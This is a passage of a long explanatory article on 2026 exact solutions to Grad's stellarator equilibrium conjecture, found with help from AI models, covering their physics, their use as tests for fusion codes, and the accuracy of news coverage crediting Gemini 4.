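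The prompts and failed attempts matter most for judging what the model did. "Steered" could mean that the authors occasionally told the agents to keep going, or that they suggested trying a term odd in height. Landreman, who knew the original solutions better than anyone, was one of those steering. The failed attempts would show whether the agents went through the list of open questions and solved the easiest, or tried only one and solved it.

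Both changes are small and leave Landreman's proofs almost intact. An expert trying to break the symmetry might well have tried them, especially the complex constant, which is a standard kind of change. But finding them took two different ideas, one for each family, and most small changes to an exact solution destroy it. The authors credit the agents with proposing the solutions, which is more than routine calculation.

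Whether the formulas are right doesn't depend on how much the authors guided the agents, and anyone can check the formulas in the same way as Landreman's originals. Issan and colleagues succeeded again with a similar Gemini 4 workflow in their November paper on other numbers of field periods, where they also posed the problem and guided the agents.

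## Which kinds of equilibrium are now known to exist?

By the end of November 2026, every question on Landreman's September list had at least a partial answer except the last, about exact quasisymmetry. Google DeepMind's October paper settled the question about stellarator symmetry. Exact solutions now also exist for any number of field periods, for a constant irrational rotational transform, and for fields with no pressure gradient. Two more results cover cases that were not on the list: plasmas with no symmetry at all and knotted plasmas.

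### Any number of field periods

Landreman's solutions and their October generalisations have two field periods. Most real stellarators have at least three, and the Large Helical Device in Japan has ten. On 6 November, Issan and colleagues published formulas that work for any whole number of field periods.

They describe the plasma through its field lines. Two labels, ρ and η, pick out a line, and an angle ζ gives the position along it. In the simplest axisymmetric case, each line is a horizontal circle of radius ρ at height η, which in complex notation is

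x + iy = ρ e^(iζ),  z = η

Adding a multiple of sin Nζ to z makes every field line ripple up and down N times per trip. The equilibrium equations then contain terms that oscillate N and 2N times per trip. The pressure cannot change along a field line, so ripples in the horizontal position must cancel these terms.

If the N segments are identical, the horizontal position can contain only waves e^(imζ) in which m is 1 plus a multiple of N. Two such waves interact at the difference of their frequencies. Three consecutive waves therefore produce oscillations at N and 2N and nothing higher, which is exactly what the cancellation needs. One of the three must have m = 1, because the magnetic axis goes round the ring once. It can be the lowest, the middle or the highest, and each choice gives a family:

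| Family | Frequencies m | Rotational transform |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1+N, 1+2N | 0, for N ≥ 1 |
| Second | 1−N, 1, 1+N | 0 for N ≥ 2, or ±N for N ≥ 3 |
| Third | 1−2N, 1−N, 1 | ±N, for N ≥ 3 |

With this form, the equations reduce to simple equations in ρ alone, and the size of each wave is a combination of powers of ρ. Every field line closes after one trip and takes the same time, 2π, so the Hamada condition holds. When ι = N, a line winds once the short way around in each field period.

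Some members of the first family have mirror symmetry, which makes them explicit versions of the equilibria Lortz proved to exist in 1970. Unlike Lortz's proof, the formulas guarantee nested tori and hold without assuming a small pressure. For N = 3, the magnetic axis rises and falls by about a quarter of its radius three times per trip around the torus, while its distance from the vertical line through the hole varies by only 2% either way. Grad's exception for reflection covers these members but not the rest of the three families.

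The second and third families both reach ι = ±N, but the second allows only very thin plasmas. For N = 5, its nested surfaces break down at a boundary value of ψ near 0.006, against about 0.05 in the third. Issan and colleagues also proved that all three families are unstable. For the mirror-symmetric plasmas, they extended the magnetic field into a thin vacuum layer outside the edge, using a series in ψ − δ, where δ is the value of ψ at the edge. The other plasmas carry a net current round the ring, which makes the outside field harder to construct.

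Gemini 4 agents worked on this paper in Antigravity too. The authors posed the problem of finding equilibria with three or more field periods and guided the agents through the analysis. Gemini also helped prepare the manuscript and the scripts for checking and plotting, and the authors reviewed and validated the derivations. Their account is shorter than the October one, gives no times, and doesn't specify whether the agents or the authors thought of using three waves.

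### No symmetry at all

The plasmas described by the October formulas lack stellarator symmetry but still look the same after a half-turn about the vertical axis. A week after the paper on field periods, de Lacy and Sato published an equilibrium with no symmetry of any kind.

The equilibrium's magnetic axis is a circle of radius 1. De Lacy and Sato constructed the plasma outwards from this circle as a power series in the distance from it, solving the equations one order at a time. Earlier expansions of this kind had no proof of convergence. Here ι is 2 on every surface, so every field line closes after one trip around the torus and no small divisors appear. This allowed De Lacy and Sato to bound all the coefficients and prove that the series converges close to the axis.

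At second order, the equations leave part of the shape free. De Lacy and Sato used this freedom to push the round cross-sections towards triangles by an amount proportional to

cos 3θ + sin 5θ

where θ is the angle round the ring. A corner of the triangle points outwards where this sum is positive and inwards where it is negative. The first term repeats every 120 degrees and the second every 72, so only a full turn preserves both. Combining a cosine with a sine also excludes any symmetry that reverses the direction round the ring, and a third-order term in the pressure excludes reflection in the horizontal plane.

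The solution is the sum of an infinite series, so a computer can only approximate it. When de Lacy and Sato included terms up to degree 18, the largest force error they found was about a millionth of one percent of the pressure gradient on a surface roughly 0.07 from the axis, and 3.6% on a surface roughly 0.17 from it. They did not prove that the series converges as far out as the surfaces they plotted, so the plasma may have to be very thin. GPT-6 Astra Ultra, another version of OpenAI's model, assisted in the discovery.

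### Vacuum fields

Landreman also asked whether exact asymmetric fields with nested surfaces exist without any current. Grad's resonance argument does not apply to these vacuum fields, because they have no pressure gradient. But without symmetry, field lines near a rational surface usually form separate tubes called magnetic islands, with chaotic lines between them. Two groups found exact exceptions in October.

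López (2026), in *Exact nonsymmetric vacuum magnetic field with nested toroidal flux surfaces*, derived one from a cubic equation. At each point (x, y, z), solve

2ic³ + (x − iy + 2)c² − 2zc − (x + iy) = 0

for the complex number c. The magnetic field is the gradient of the phase of c, so its curl is zero. Its divergence is zero as well, because of how the position enters the equation. The coefficients of x, y and z are c² − 1, −i(c² + 1) and −2c, and their squares add up to zero. This makes the logarithm of c satisfy Laplace's equation, and the phase is the imaginary part of that logarithm.

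Along a field line, the size of c stays constant while its phase runs through 360 degrees, and then the line closes. Each line winds once round the magnetic axis in the negative direction before closing, so ι = −1 on every surface. A cubic has three roots, and the field is well defined only if one can pick the same root consistently throughout the plasma. López proved that this is possible, using a computer program that divides the plasma into small boxes and computes guaranteed bounds on all three roots in each one.

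Sengupta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Nonsymmetric Vacuum Magnetic Fields with Nested Toroidal Surfaces*, found families of vacuum fields with adjustable rotational transform. In two dimensions, the real or imaginary part of any smooth function of a complex variable solves Laplace's equation. They used a three-dimensional counterpart of this fact, discovered by the mathematician E. T. Whittaker. Their coordinates come from families of confocal ellipsoids or paraboloids and related surfaces. In these coordinates, the magnetic potential is the imaginary part of a sum of two complex functions.

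The two functions must repeat after one trip around the torus and have turning points around which closed flux surfaces can form. Jacobi elliptic functions meet both requirements because they repeat in the real and imaginary directions. One period matches the trip around the torus, and the turning points of the two functions together mark the magnetic axis. An explicit label stays constant along each field line, which proves that the surfaces are nested, including the rational ones.

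In the paraboloid family, ι is exactly the same on every surface and can be irrational, for example 1/√5 (about 0.447). When ι is irrational, every field line passes arbitrarily close to every point of its surface. This answers Landreman's question about a constant irrational transform, but only for a vacuum. In the ellipsoid family, ι varies from surface to surface. In one member, it is √2/7 (about 0.202) on the axis and falls by 27% towards the edge. These fields solve the problem of finding a vacuum field with sheared transform, which López had listed as open.

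Both papers used AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. López directed a team of agents that discovered the solutions, and GPT-6 Astra proposed the connection to an older mathematical paper on which the cubic depends. Sengupta and colleagues used two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for derivations, calculations and drafting.

### Putting pressure into a vacuum field

A vacuum field can also serve as the starting point for a plasma with pressure, provided that the pressure may differ by direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a transformation that Clemente had introduced for axisymmetric plasmas. Take a vacuum field B₀ and multiply it by a positive function f that is constant on each flux surface. For a constant mean pressure P, the new field fB₀ is in balance if the pressures along and across the field are

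p_∥ = P + Q,  p_⊥ = P − Q,  with Q = (f² − 1)|B₀|²/2

The stronger field pulls harder along its lines and pushes harder across them, and the difference between the two pressures exactly cancels both changes. Multiplying by f changes the field's strength but not its direction, so the flux surfaces and ι stay the same. Unlike Landreman's, these solutions connect continuously to a vacuum field in a plasma of fixed shape.

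Real plasmas can have pressures that differ by direction, because beams of fast particles and radio waves heat a plasma unevenly. But Grad's conjecture concerns a pressure that is the same in all directions, so equilibria with these pressures neither support nor refute it.

### Force-free fields

In a Beltrami field, which physicists also call force-free, any current runs parallel to the field. The simplest type with a current satisfies ∇×B = λB, where λ is a nonzero constant. Earlier proofs gave asymmetric fields of this type with many nested tori, but with gaps between them where the field lines may behave differently. On 25 November, Sengupta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) gave closed formulas for fields whose tori leave no gaps, in *Exact force-free three-dimensional toroidal equilibria and the sawtooth q(0) problem*. They started from the ellipsoid coordinates of their vacuum paper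 and again used Codex and Claude Code.

They describe these fields as counterexamples to a pressure-free version of Grad's conjecture. The fields answer Landreman's question, but the 2020 formulation does not cover them because it requires nested pressure surfaces.

The fields are also relevant to an old puzzle about tokamaks. The core of a tokamak plasma often heats up slowly and then suddenly loses heat, in a repeating cycle of what are called sawtooth crashes. A standard model predicts that ι on the magnetic axis is at most 1 after a crash, but some measured values are higher. J. B. Taylor theorized that turbulence leaves a plasma in the state of least magnetic energy that its magnetic flux and the linking of its field lines allow. Sengupta and colleagues found such states with ι above 1 on the axis and below 1 at the edge, and a smooth surface of closed field lines in between. They did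 not show that a real crash leads to one of these states.

### Plasmas tied in knots

A theorem that Enciso and colleagues published in November implies that a constant irrational transform is also possible with an ordinary pressure that falls from the axis to the edge. For every type of knot and every positive number κ, there is a smooth equilibrium in a torus tied in that knot, with nested pressure surfaces and a field that is nowhere zero. On every surface, the field lines make κ trips the long way for each turn the short way. In the convention used here, ι = 1/κ, although the zero point for counting turns in a knotted tube is partly a matter of choice. The equilibria come in families, and one can choose them to have no symmetry.

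Bending a ring cannot tie it in a knot, because its strands cannot pass through one another. Enciso and colleagues avoided this obstacle by starting with a longer solid torus that wraps around an axisymmetric plasma N times before closing, so that N layers coincide in space. Mathematicians call this wrapping a covering map. The equilibrium equations involve only the immediate surroundings of each point, so every layer is in equilibrium despite the overlap.

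The layers can then move apart independently. In any one slice through the ring, the N copies of the axis start at a single point. Each copy shifts slightly in its own direction, and the directions change gradually round the ring so that each copy joins the next after one trip. The axis becomes a braid of N strands with its ends joined. J. W. Alexander proved in 1923 that every knot can take this form. The trefoil, the simplest knot, is a braid of two strands that cross three times.

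The thick layers still overlap after this small shift, but a thin enough tube around the new axis does not intersect itself, so Enciso and colleagues keep only that tube. They then use a Nash–Moser argument, like the one for the bent columns, to find the corrections that make the force balance exact.

One trip round the knot corresponds to N trips round the original ring, so the original must make Nκ long trips per short turn. The proof requires Nκ > 1. For a trefoil with κ = 0.3, a two-strand braid gives only 0.6. But one can add strands to a braid without changing the knot, and four strands give 1.2.

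Small divisors arise again here because an irrational κ can be extremely close to a fraction. Enciso and colleagues divide only where the divisor is safely large. For the other waves, they treat the displacement across the surfaces as another unknown and recover the rest of the motion from the current. The method works for every irrational κ, however close it is to fractions. Field lines never close when κ is irrational, so these equilibria refute both the narrower version of the conjecture and the 2020 version.

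The result is weaker when the rotational transform ι varies from surface to surface, which is called shear. The proof then gives knotted equilibria with any chosen finite number of derivatives, but the amount of shear it allows shrinks to zero as that number grows. The method therefore does not produce smooth knotted equilibria with shear, though they may still exist. Landreman's sheared family already provides smooth examples without a knot.

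The theorem gives no formula, and the construction determines the shape of the plasma's edge. There still seems to be no explicit formula with ordinary pressure and a constant irrational transform. Enciso and colleagues state that they used ChatGPT to explore the mathematics, do calculations, search the literature, and organise, draft and revise the manuscript, but they do not name a model version.

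### Exact quasisymmetry

Quasisymmetry is a symmetry of the field's strength, not of its direction or the plasma's shape. It is defined using Boozer angles, a poloidal angle θ and a toroidal angle φ chosen so that field lines are straight in these coordinates. A field is quasisymmetric if its strength on each flux surface depends on the angles only through Mθ − Kφ, where M and K are fixed whole numbers. A field that satisfies this condition exactly confines drifting particles as well as a tokamak does, even though the plasma may look completely asymmetric. *Single-Shot Single-Stage Stellarators* (2026) measures how far a field departs from the condition.

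One can rule out many fields by looking at the magnetic axis. The poloidal angle has no meaning there, so unless M = 0 the field strength must be constant along the axis. In Landreman's family with ι = 2, it obeys

|B|² = 1 − ε² sin² 2ζ

on the axis. In the worked example with ε = 1/2, the strength therefore falls from 1 to 0.866 within an eighth of a trip.

The case M = 0 fails for a different reason, which *The Geometry of Flux Surfaces with Quasi-Poloidal Symmetry* (2026) explains. The field strength would not change in any direction across the axis, and force balance would then make the axis straight, which is impossible for a closed curve. The argument does not apply if the field vanishes on the axis or the current there is infinite, but neither happens in Landreman's family, so that family is not quasisymmetric. The sheared vacuum field that Bhattacharjee and colleagues plotted is not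 quasisymmetric either, because its strength has isolated peaks on a flux surface, whereas a quasisymmetric field would have ridges that run all the way round.

No one yet knows whether any exact quasisymmetric equilibrium exists apart from axisymmetric ones. In 1991 Garren and Boozer expanded the equations in the distance from the axis and found more conditions than unknowns, starting at third order. This suggests that no such equilibria exist but does not prove it. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, a system with too many conditions can still have solutions, and Grad's problem turned out to be an example.

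Grad's conjecture is correct for analytic equilibria, those that convergent power series describe near every point, if the field's strength is constant on each pressure surface. This is an extreme case, because constant strength on each surface is a stronger condition than quasisymmetry. Peralta-Salas and Slobodeanu (2026) proved in *A symmetry theorem for localizable steady solutions of the 3D Euler equations* that any such equilibrium must have a true geometric symmetry.

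### The results compared

All nine papers in the table disclose help from AI models. Google's Gemini 4 contributed to two, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both contributed to the other seven. "Uniform" pressure means no pressure gradient. All dates are in 2026.

| Result | Pressure | Rotational transform | Symmetry | Formula or proof | AI models disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, September | Varies | Infinite | N field periods, N large | Existence proof | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, later models |
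| Landreman, September | Varies | 2, or sheared | Two field periods, stellarator symmetry | Formula | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
| Issan and colleagues, October | Varies | 2, or sheared | Two field periods | Formula | Gemini 4 |
| Sengupta and colleagues, October | Uniform (vacuum) | Constant, including irrational, or sheared | No continuous symmetry | Formula with elliptic functions | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
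| López, October | Uniform (vacuum) | −1 | No continuous symmetry | Formula, with a computer-assisted proof | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Issan and colleagues, November | Varies | 0 or ±N | Any number of field periods, stellarator symmetry | Formula | Gemini 4 |
| de Lacy and Sato, November | Varies | 2 | None | Convergent series | GPT-6 Astra Ultra |
| Enciso and colleagues, November | Varies | Any positive constant; sheared only with finite smoothness | None | Existence proof | ChatGPT |
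| Sengupta and colleagues, November | Uniform (force-free) | Sheared | No continuous symmetry in general | Formula with elliptic functions | Codex, Claude Code |

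## Does the result help to build a fusion reactor?

The result helps only indirectly. None of the exact solutions is a reactor design or is presented as one. Landreman expects them to be "practically useful as tests of numerical equilibrium codes", the programs physicists use to design stellarators. The Google DeepMind team also offers its formulas as benchmarks, which are test problems with known answers.

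### How the codes find an equilibrium

In a typical calculation, a designer specifies the outer surface of the plasma and the profiles of pressure and current, and the code works out the field inside. VMEC (1983) and DESC (2020) both describe the plasma as a set of nested tori, called flux surfaces, and adjust their shapes. VMEC minimizes the total energy, which balances the forces. DESC reduces the leftover force directly. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues point out that because both codes assume nested flux surfaces, neither can find a magnetic island or a chaotic region.

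SPEC makes a weaker assumption. It divides the plasma into a limited number of shells, each at constant pressure, and the pressure jumps from one shell to the next. The surfaces between shells must be tori, but inside a shell the field lines can form islands or wander. Three other codes, PIES, HINT and SIESTA, do not assume nested surfaces at all.

Exact axisymmetric solutions such as Solov'ev's can test only the two-dimensional part of such a code. For asymmetric plasmas, physicists have mostly had to compare one code with another or look at the leftover force. A disagreement between VMEC and DESC doesn't show which is wrong, and they may share a mistake even when they agree. Both assume nested surfaces. A small leftover force is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how far the computed field is from the true one. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues note that neural networks have recently reached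 lower leftover forces than the conventional codes, but without an exact answer it is hard to tell how much closer the networks' fields are to the true field.

With a formula, the tester can give the code the exact outer surface and profiles, then compare everything it computes inside with the known field, and any difference is the code's error. Landreman also derived averages that correspond to quantities VMEC outputs. For the worked example with ε = 1/2 and δ = 1/64, VMEC should give an average field strength of about 0.944 and a beta of about 0.0351.

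### What the first tests found

In the most revealing published test so far, Sengupta and colleagues ran four codes on two of their exact vacuum fields. The codes were SPEC, DESC and two versions of VMEC, one of them published by the company Proxima Fusion. As the resolution increased, VMEC's error in the rotational transform ι fell to a few hundred-thousandths far from the magnetic axis, but next to the axis it stayed between 0.001 and 0.003 at every resolution they tried. The older version, VMEC2000, did not converge on the field with sheared transform.

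Physicists already knew that VMEC is inaccurate near the axis, but the exact fields show by how much. An error of the same size would completely hide the shear in Landreman's sheared example, where ι changes by only about 0.0009 from the axis to the edge.

SPEC and DESC did far better, with errors between about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻¹¹. However, SPEC received the exact magnetic axis as the centre of its coordinates, and DESC started from the exact surfaces. The test shows that these codes can represent the right answer very accurately, but it is weaker evidence that they would reach it from a poor first guess.

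Exact solutions also show which shapes a code can't handle. VMEC and DESC work only if each flux surface appears as a single closed curve in every vertical slice through the ring. López, a physicist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, therefore suggests testing VMEC on a much thinner version of the cubic-equation plasma. For knotted plasmas, López suggests GVEC, a code with more flexible coordinates.

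### The coefficients a symmetric test misses

These codes store the shape of each flux surface as a sum of waves in a poloidal angle θ and a toroidal angle φ. In general, the distance R from the vertical axis and the height Z each need both cosines and sines:

R = Σ [R_c cos(mθ − nφ) + R_s sin(mθ − nφ)]

Z = Σ [Z_c cos(mθ − nφ) + Z_s sin(mθ − nφ)]

Stellarator symmetry requires R to stay the same and Z to change sign when both angles change sign. This makes R_s and Z_c zero, which removes half the unknowns. Code with the wrong sign for R_s would therefore still pass every test on a stellarator-symmetric plasma.

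Landreman's September solutions cannot reveal such a mistake, but the October formulas that Issan and colleagues found with Gemini 4 can. This helps reactor design only modestly, because most stellarators have the symmetry and designers can leave those coefficients at zero.

### When the plasma sets its own edge

In a real machine, engineers choose the coils, and the plasma settles into whatever shape balances their field. Free-boundary codes predict this shape. They must compute the field correctly on both sides of the plasma's edge without being given the edge's position.

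There has been little evidence of how well codes do this. A common check is to measure how much magnetic field crosses the plasma's computed edge, since none should. *Single-Shot Single-Stage Stellarators* (2026) reports that, for plasmas with pressure, no earlier published calculation had a normalised error below about 3 × 10⁻⁵. It also notes that one comparison of the codes DESC and VMEC gave their free-boundary errors only relative to each other.

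The outside field that Issan and colleagues constructed in November provides an exact test for these codes. It matches the plasma's field in strength and direction at the edge, where the pressure falls to zero. A tester can subtract the field produced by the plasma's own current from this outside field and enter the remainder into the code as if it came from coils. The code should then recover the known edge. So far this works only for the mirror-symmetric plasmas with zero rotational transform, which stellarator designers would not want to build.

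### Balanced but unstable

An equilibrium can still be useless if a small disturbance grows. A pencil balanced on its point is in equilibrium too.

In an interchange instability, neighbouring tubes of magnetic field lines swap places and carry their plasma with them. A tube that moves outwards enters a region of lower pressure, so it can expand and release energy. Shear in the field can prevent this by making field lines on neighbouring surfaces point in slightly different directions, so that they cannot swap without bending. A magnetic well can also prevent it, because a tube's volume shrinks as it moves outwards, which compresses the plasma.

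The three November families have neither. Every field line has the same circuit integral, 2π, so a tube takes up the same volume wherever it sits. A pure swap then costs no energy and releases none. Issan and colleagues added a second motion within the flux surfaces, with a small size ε (unrelated to the ε that measures asymmetry), and calculated the total change in energy:

δW = ½ ∫ g² [−2ε + ε²(|B|² + γp)] dV

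Here g measures how far the swap carries plasma towards lower pressure, and γ measures how strongly the plasma resists compression. The second motion lets plasma expand where the swap moves it outwards and squeezes it where the swap moves it inwards. The energy released is proportional to ε, but the energy needed to change the field and the plasma's volume is proportional to ε². If |B|² + γp were 1, for instance, the bracket at ε = 0.1 would be −0.2 + 0.01 = −0.19. The energy always falls when ε is small enough, so all three families are unstable.

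The motion stops at the plasma's edge, so even a rigid wall pressed against the plasma would not prevent it. The proof gives no growth rate, so it does not show how quickly the plasma would be lost.

It also does not apply to the earlier formulas. Landreman did not analyse stability in September, nor did Issan and colleagues in October, and no one else appears to have published an analysis of those families. Two of them have shear, which can resist interchange, so their stability must be calculated separately.

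The outlook is better for plasmas whose pressure differs by direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that, in a standard fluid model, a small disturbance cannot have negative energy if the pressure across the field is at most about 3.79 times the pressure along it. The usual source of interchange energy cancels exactly. But the average of the two pressures is the same throughout these plasmas, so the pressure does not peak in the middle, and something at the edge has to hold the plasma in.

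### How far the formulas are from a machine

The September and October solutions have only two field periods, while HSX in Wisconsin and TJ-II in Spain have four, and Wendelstein 7-X and the Large Helical Device have more. The November formulas can match any of these numbers, but only with closed field lines and an unstable plasma.

A reactor design also needs coils. A formula for the field inside the plasma does not specify which currents outside would produce it, and the coils required may be impossible to build. Neither Landreman nor Issan and colleagues tried to find such coils. Sengupta and colleagues leave this to future work for their vacuum fields.

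Neither Landreman nor the Google team calculated transport, the rate at which heat and particles leak out. Field lines stay on nested surfaces, but particles drift across them. A trapped particle drifts along contours of a quantity called the second adiabatic invariant, and it stays confined if its contour closes inside the plasma. Two of the exact vacuum fields differ sharply in this respect, although both have perfectly nested surfaces. In one, Bhattacharjee and colleagues mapped this quantity in 36 cases and found no minimum or maximum for contours to close around. In the other, they found a minimum at all 32 field strengths they tested.

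No experiment has tested any of these solutions. Stellarator builders have made progress using approximate equilibria from the codes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that Wendelstein 7-X has already demonstrated the kind of reduced losses its designers aimed for.

### Reassurance and its limits

Landreman, a consultant for the fusion company Type One Energy, also sees a theoretical benefit, finding it "reassuring to know with certainty" that strongly asymmetric equilibria with perfect flux surfaces exist in principle.

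That reassurance applies to the solutions people have found, not to an arbitrary stellarator designed by computer. Fusion physicists outside the author teams make the same distinction. Sengupta and colleagues write that asymmetric vacuum fields generically develop islands and chaotic field lines. López writes that numerical optimisation can suppress these without proving that an exact nested field exists. The vacuum field matters even for a plasma with pressure, because it provides most of the confinement in present experiments and when a reactor starts up.

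The main difficulty is that a designer chooses the outer surface first, whereas the exact constructions produce it at the end. De Lacy and Sato warn that fixing the boundary as well as the other data in their construction may overconstrain the problem. VMEC can therefore return nested tori for a boundary that has no exact smooth equilibrium.

This second reading matters more for engineering. A stellarator can work without perfect surfaces as long as its islands are small enough, and its coils always have small errors. It is still unknown, even for the vacuum fields, whether the surfaces of an exact solution would survive those errors.

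## Were the news reports accurate?

The headlines' main claim, that Gemini 4 disproved Grad's conjecture, was wrong. Three mathematicians had disproved it two weeks before Google's team posted its paper. The headlines exaggerated a real result, though, and some outlets described it well.

### What the outlets published

Udinmwen's article for the technology site TechRadar appeared on 20 October 2026 with different titles for Apple's news app, search engines and social media. In the Apple title, which opens with the quotation "It's over, AI won", Gemini 4 Argon "shatters" the 59-year-old conjecture in just a few hours. In the search engine title, it only "helps shatter" a long-standing theory. The social media title, "AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors", leaves out the conjecture and is nearly right, although no reactor uses these fields. TechRadar also wrote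 two short summaries. One contrasts humans who "stalled for 59 years" with an AI that found a way in hours, and the other describes the model as "beating decades of physics theory".

On the same day, Techgear, a Greek technology site, reported that Gemini had solved a 59-year-old problem and provided new data for stabilising plasma.

In Spain, Qué!'s *Gemini 4 Argon tumba en horas una conjetura de fusión nuclear* (2026) followed on 28 October. According to the headline, Argon toppled in hours a conjecture that had stood since 1967. The summary is more careful, crediting Argon with finding candidates that generalise existing solutions and adding that humans verified every step. But it also describes those existing solutions as blocked since 1967, although Landreman had published them only five weeks earlier.

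These outlets were late to the story. On 30 September Darth Sahara (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Pro помогла опровергнуть 59-летнюю гипотезу о невозможности сложных стеллараторов*, had already told readers of the Russian technology site iXBT that OpenAI's model had helped disprove the same 59-year-old conjecture. The article leaves out Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor, who had submitted their disproof a day before Landreman's paper. Its title also misstates the conjecture as a claim that complex stellarators are impossible, although physicists had been running stellarators for decades. But Darth Sahara explained that Landreman used the model to search for solutions and then checked the equations by hand, and listed solutions without stellarator symmetry among the questions still open. Gemini's agents answered that question, and Google's team posted the answer five days after the article appeared.

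The most accurate report was 林 (2026), *Gemini 4協助擴展核融合磁場解，讓模擬程式多了驗算基準* (roughly, "Gemini 4 helps extend magnetic-field solutions for fusion, giving simulation codes another benchmark"), published in Taiwan on 17 October, three days before TechRadar's. 林 gave the dates of all three papers, credited the two from September with the counterexamples, and described what the agents and the authors each did. 林 used Google's announcement, the papers and a few pages from research institutes, all of which were public, so the other outlets could have written the same story.

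### What Google claimed

Google's own claim was much narrower than the headlines. Kavukcuoglu announced Argon's general release on 13 October. By 林's account, the announcement describes Google researchers working with Landreman to obtain a broader set of magnetic-field solutions, which fusion researchers can use to test stellarator codes. This description is correct and does not credit Gemini with a disproof. The phrase "Built to solve your hardest problems" in the announcement's title is a slogan for the model in general. The outlets that reported that Gemini shattered the conjecture are therefore responsible for that claim.

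The paper contradicts that claim. Issan and colleagues describe Landreman's solutions as counterexamples in the abstract, cite the earlier disproof in the introduction, and present their own formulas as generalisations. They mention in the last paragraph that candidates appeared "within hours". TechRadar's headline may have come from combining the counterexamples on the first page with the hours on the last, but that is only a guess. Neither of the quotations in TechRadar's titles, "It's over, AI won" and "59 years of humans vs. a few hours of AI", comes from the paper.

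### Fifty-nine years and a few hours

Grad published the conjecture in 1967, so the outlets had its age right, but their headlines wrongly gave that as the age of the question Gemini answered. That question was less than two weeks old. Landreman submitted the paper that posed it on 22 September, and Google's team posted the answer on 5 October, according to 林 (their paper is dated 7 October).

"Helps shatter" has the same fault as "shatters". Gemini could have helped only before the disproof was finished, and neither September paper lists it among the models its authors used. Qué!'s word "intact" is also wrong, because the disproof had been public for about five weeks when that headline appeared.

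The reports of hours are correct, but only for the search for candidates. Issan and colleagues don't say how many hours it took, so even "a few" is more precise than their paper.

Comparing those hours with 59 years is unfair in any case, because 59 years is how long the question stayed open, not how long people worked on it. The agents also had a head start from Landreman's paper, which did not exist as late as August 2026. A fair test would give human experts the same paper and time them, but nobody has reported doing that.

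### A "mathematical model" and a stable plasma

It is also wrong to call Argon a mathematical model. In physics, a mathematical model is a set of equations that describes a system. Here that would be the equilibrium equations, which the agents did not change. Readers could also take the phrase to mean an AI built specially for mathematics, but Argon is a general-purpose model.

Techgear's point about stabilising plasma would mislead anyone interested in fusion power more than a wrong date would. Issan and colleagues found equilibria but did not study their stability. Their paper contains formulas and calculations based on them but no measurements of a plasma, so they did not produce data in the usual sense either. 林 distinguished equilibrium from stability and told readers that stability and the loss of heat and particles need separate research.

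Techgear's version contains a little truth, because an exact equilibrium could be a useful starting point for a stability calculation. But the Google team has tested only the families from November, and all of them were unstable.

### Had humans stalled?

This claim is the hardest to judge. For 59 years, nobody found a smooth asymmetric equilibrium of the kind Grad doubted, with ordinary pressure in a closed torus, although capable people tried.

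"Stalled" is still too strong. Mathematicians had been getting closer since Lortz's mirror-symmetric equilibria of 1970, and the last partial result came less than a year before the disproof.

Mathematicians and physicists had much stronger AI models to work with in 2026 than before. Nine papers on the subject appeared within three months, all with help from AI, which is probably not a coincidence. The claim that AI found a way is therefore more accurate than the claim that Gemini did, because the models involved in the September breakthrough came from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is impossible to say how long people would have needed without these models.

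TechRadar's phrase about beating decades of physics theory is wrong. Issan and colleagues build on Solov'ev's formula and use the Hamada condition, which dates from 1962. Their result depends on earlier theory and contradicts only Grad's guess.

### Aren't the new families counterexamples too?

There is one good argument for the headlines. Each asymmetric plasma in the October paper meets the conditions of the formal 2020 conjecture but has none of the symmetries it calls for, so each is a counterexample. The sheared family also contradicts the narrower version about field lines that never close. Anyone can verify this from the October paper's formulas alone. If the September papers had never existed, the October paper would have been the disproof, and Gemini's agents would have proposed it.

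The new families add to the case against Grad's conjecture. Issan and colleagues point out that their formulas show exact solutions with a finite rotational transform can exist without stellarator symmetry. Both of Landreman's families have that symmetry, so it might have seemed necessary. The equilibria of Gómez-Serrano and colleagues already lacked it, but they could not settle the question because their rotational transform is infinite.

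This supports saying that Gemini found new counterexamples, but the headlines went further and said it had shattered or toppled the conjecture. A conjecture can be settled only once, and Landreman's formulas already give infinitely many counterexamples, one for each allowed value of ε, the number that measures the asymmetry. Anyone could produce a new one in seconds by choosing a value that Landreman had not plotted, so a new counterexample is not enough to justify those headlines.

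### Who should get the credit

Gemini deserves credit for the October formulas, which were new and answered a question that a specialist had asked in public. The agents built on earlier work, just as Landreman built on Solov'ev, but that does not count against the result.

Finding a solution where none is known, as Landreman did with GPT-6 Astra Pro, is usually harder than extending one, but nobody has reported giving both models the same task. The two papers therefore cannot show which company's model is better at this kind of mathematics, and they certainly don't show that Gemini succeeded where a competitor failed. TechRadar's and Qué!'s headlines and summaries don't mention the competitor.

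The news reports are less fair to the people involved. Qué! correctly reports that humans verified each step, but it leaves out much of what Issan and colleagues did. Most of the team work for the company that sells the model, and their paper appeared eight days before Argon's general release, so they had reason to exaggerate Gemini's part. The paper is still far more restrained than the press coverage.

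Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor lose the most credit in the headlines, because the achievement reported is theirs. The headlines and summaries in TechRadar and Qué! also omit Landreman, who asked the question and then helped Google's team answer it.
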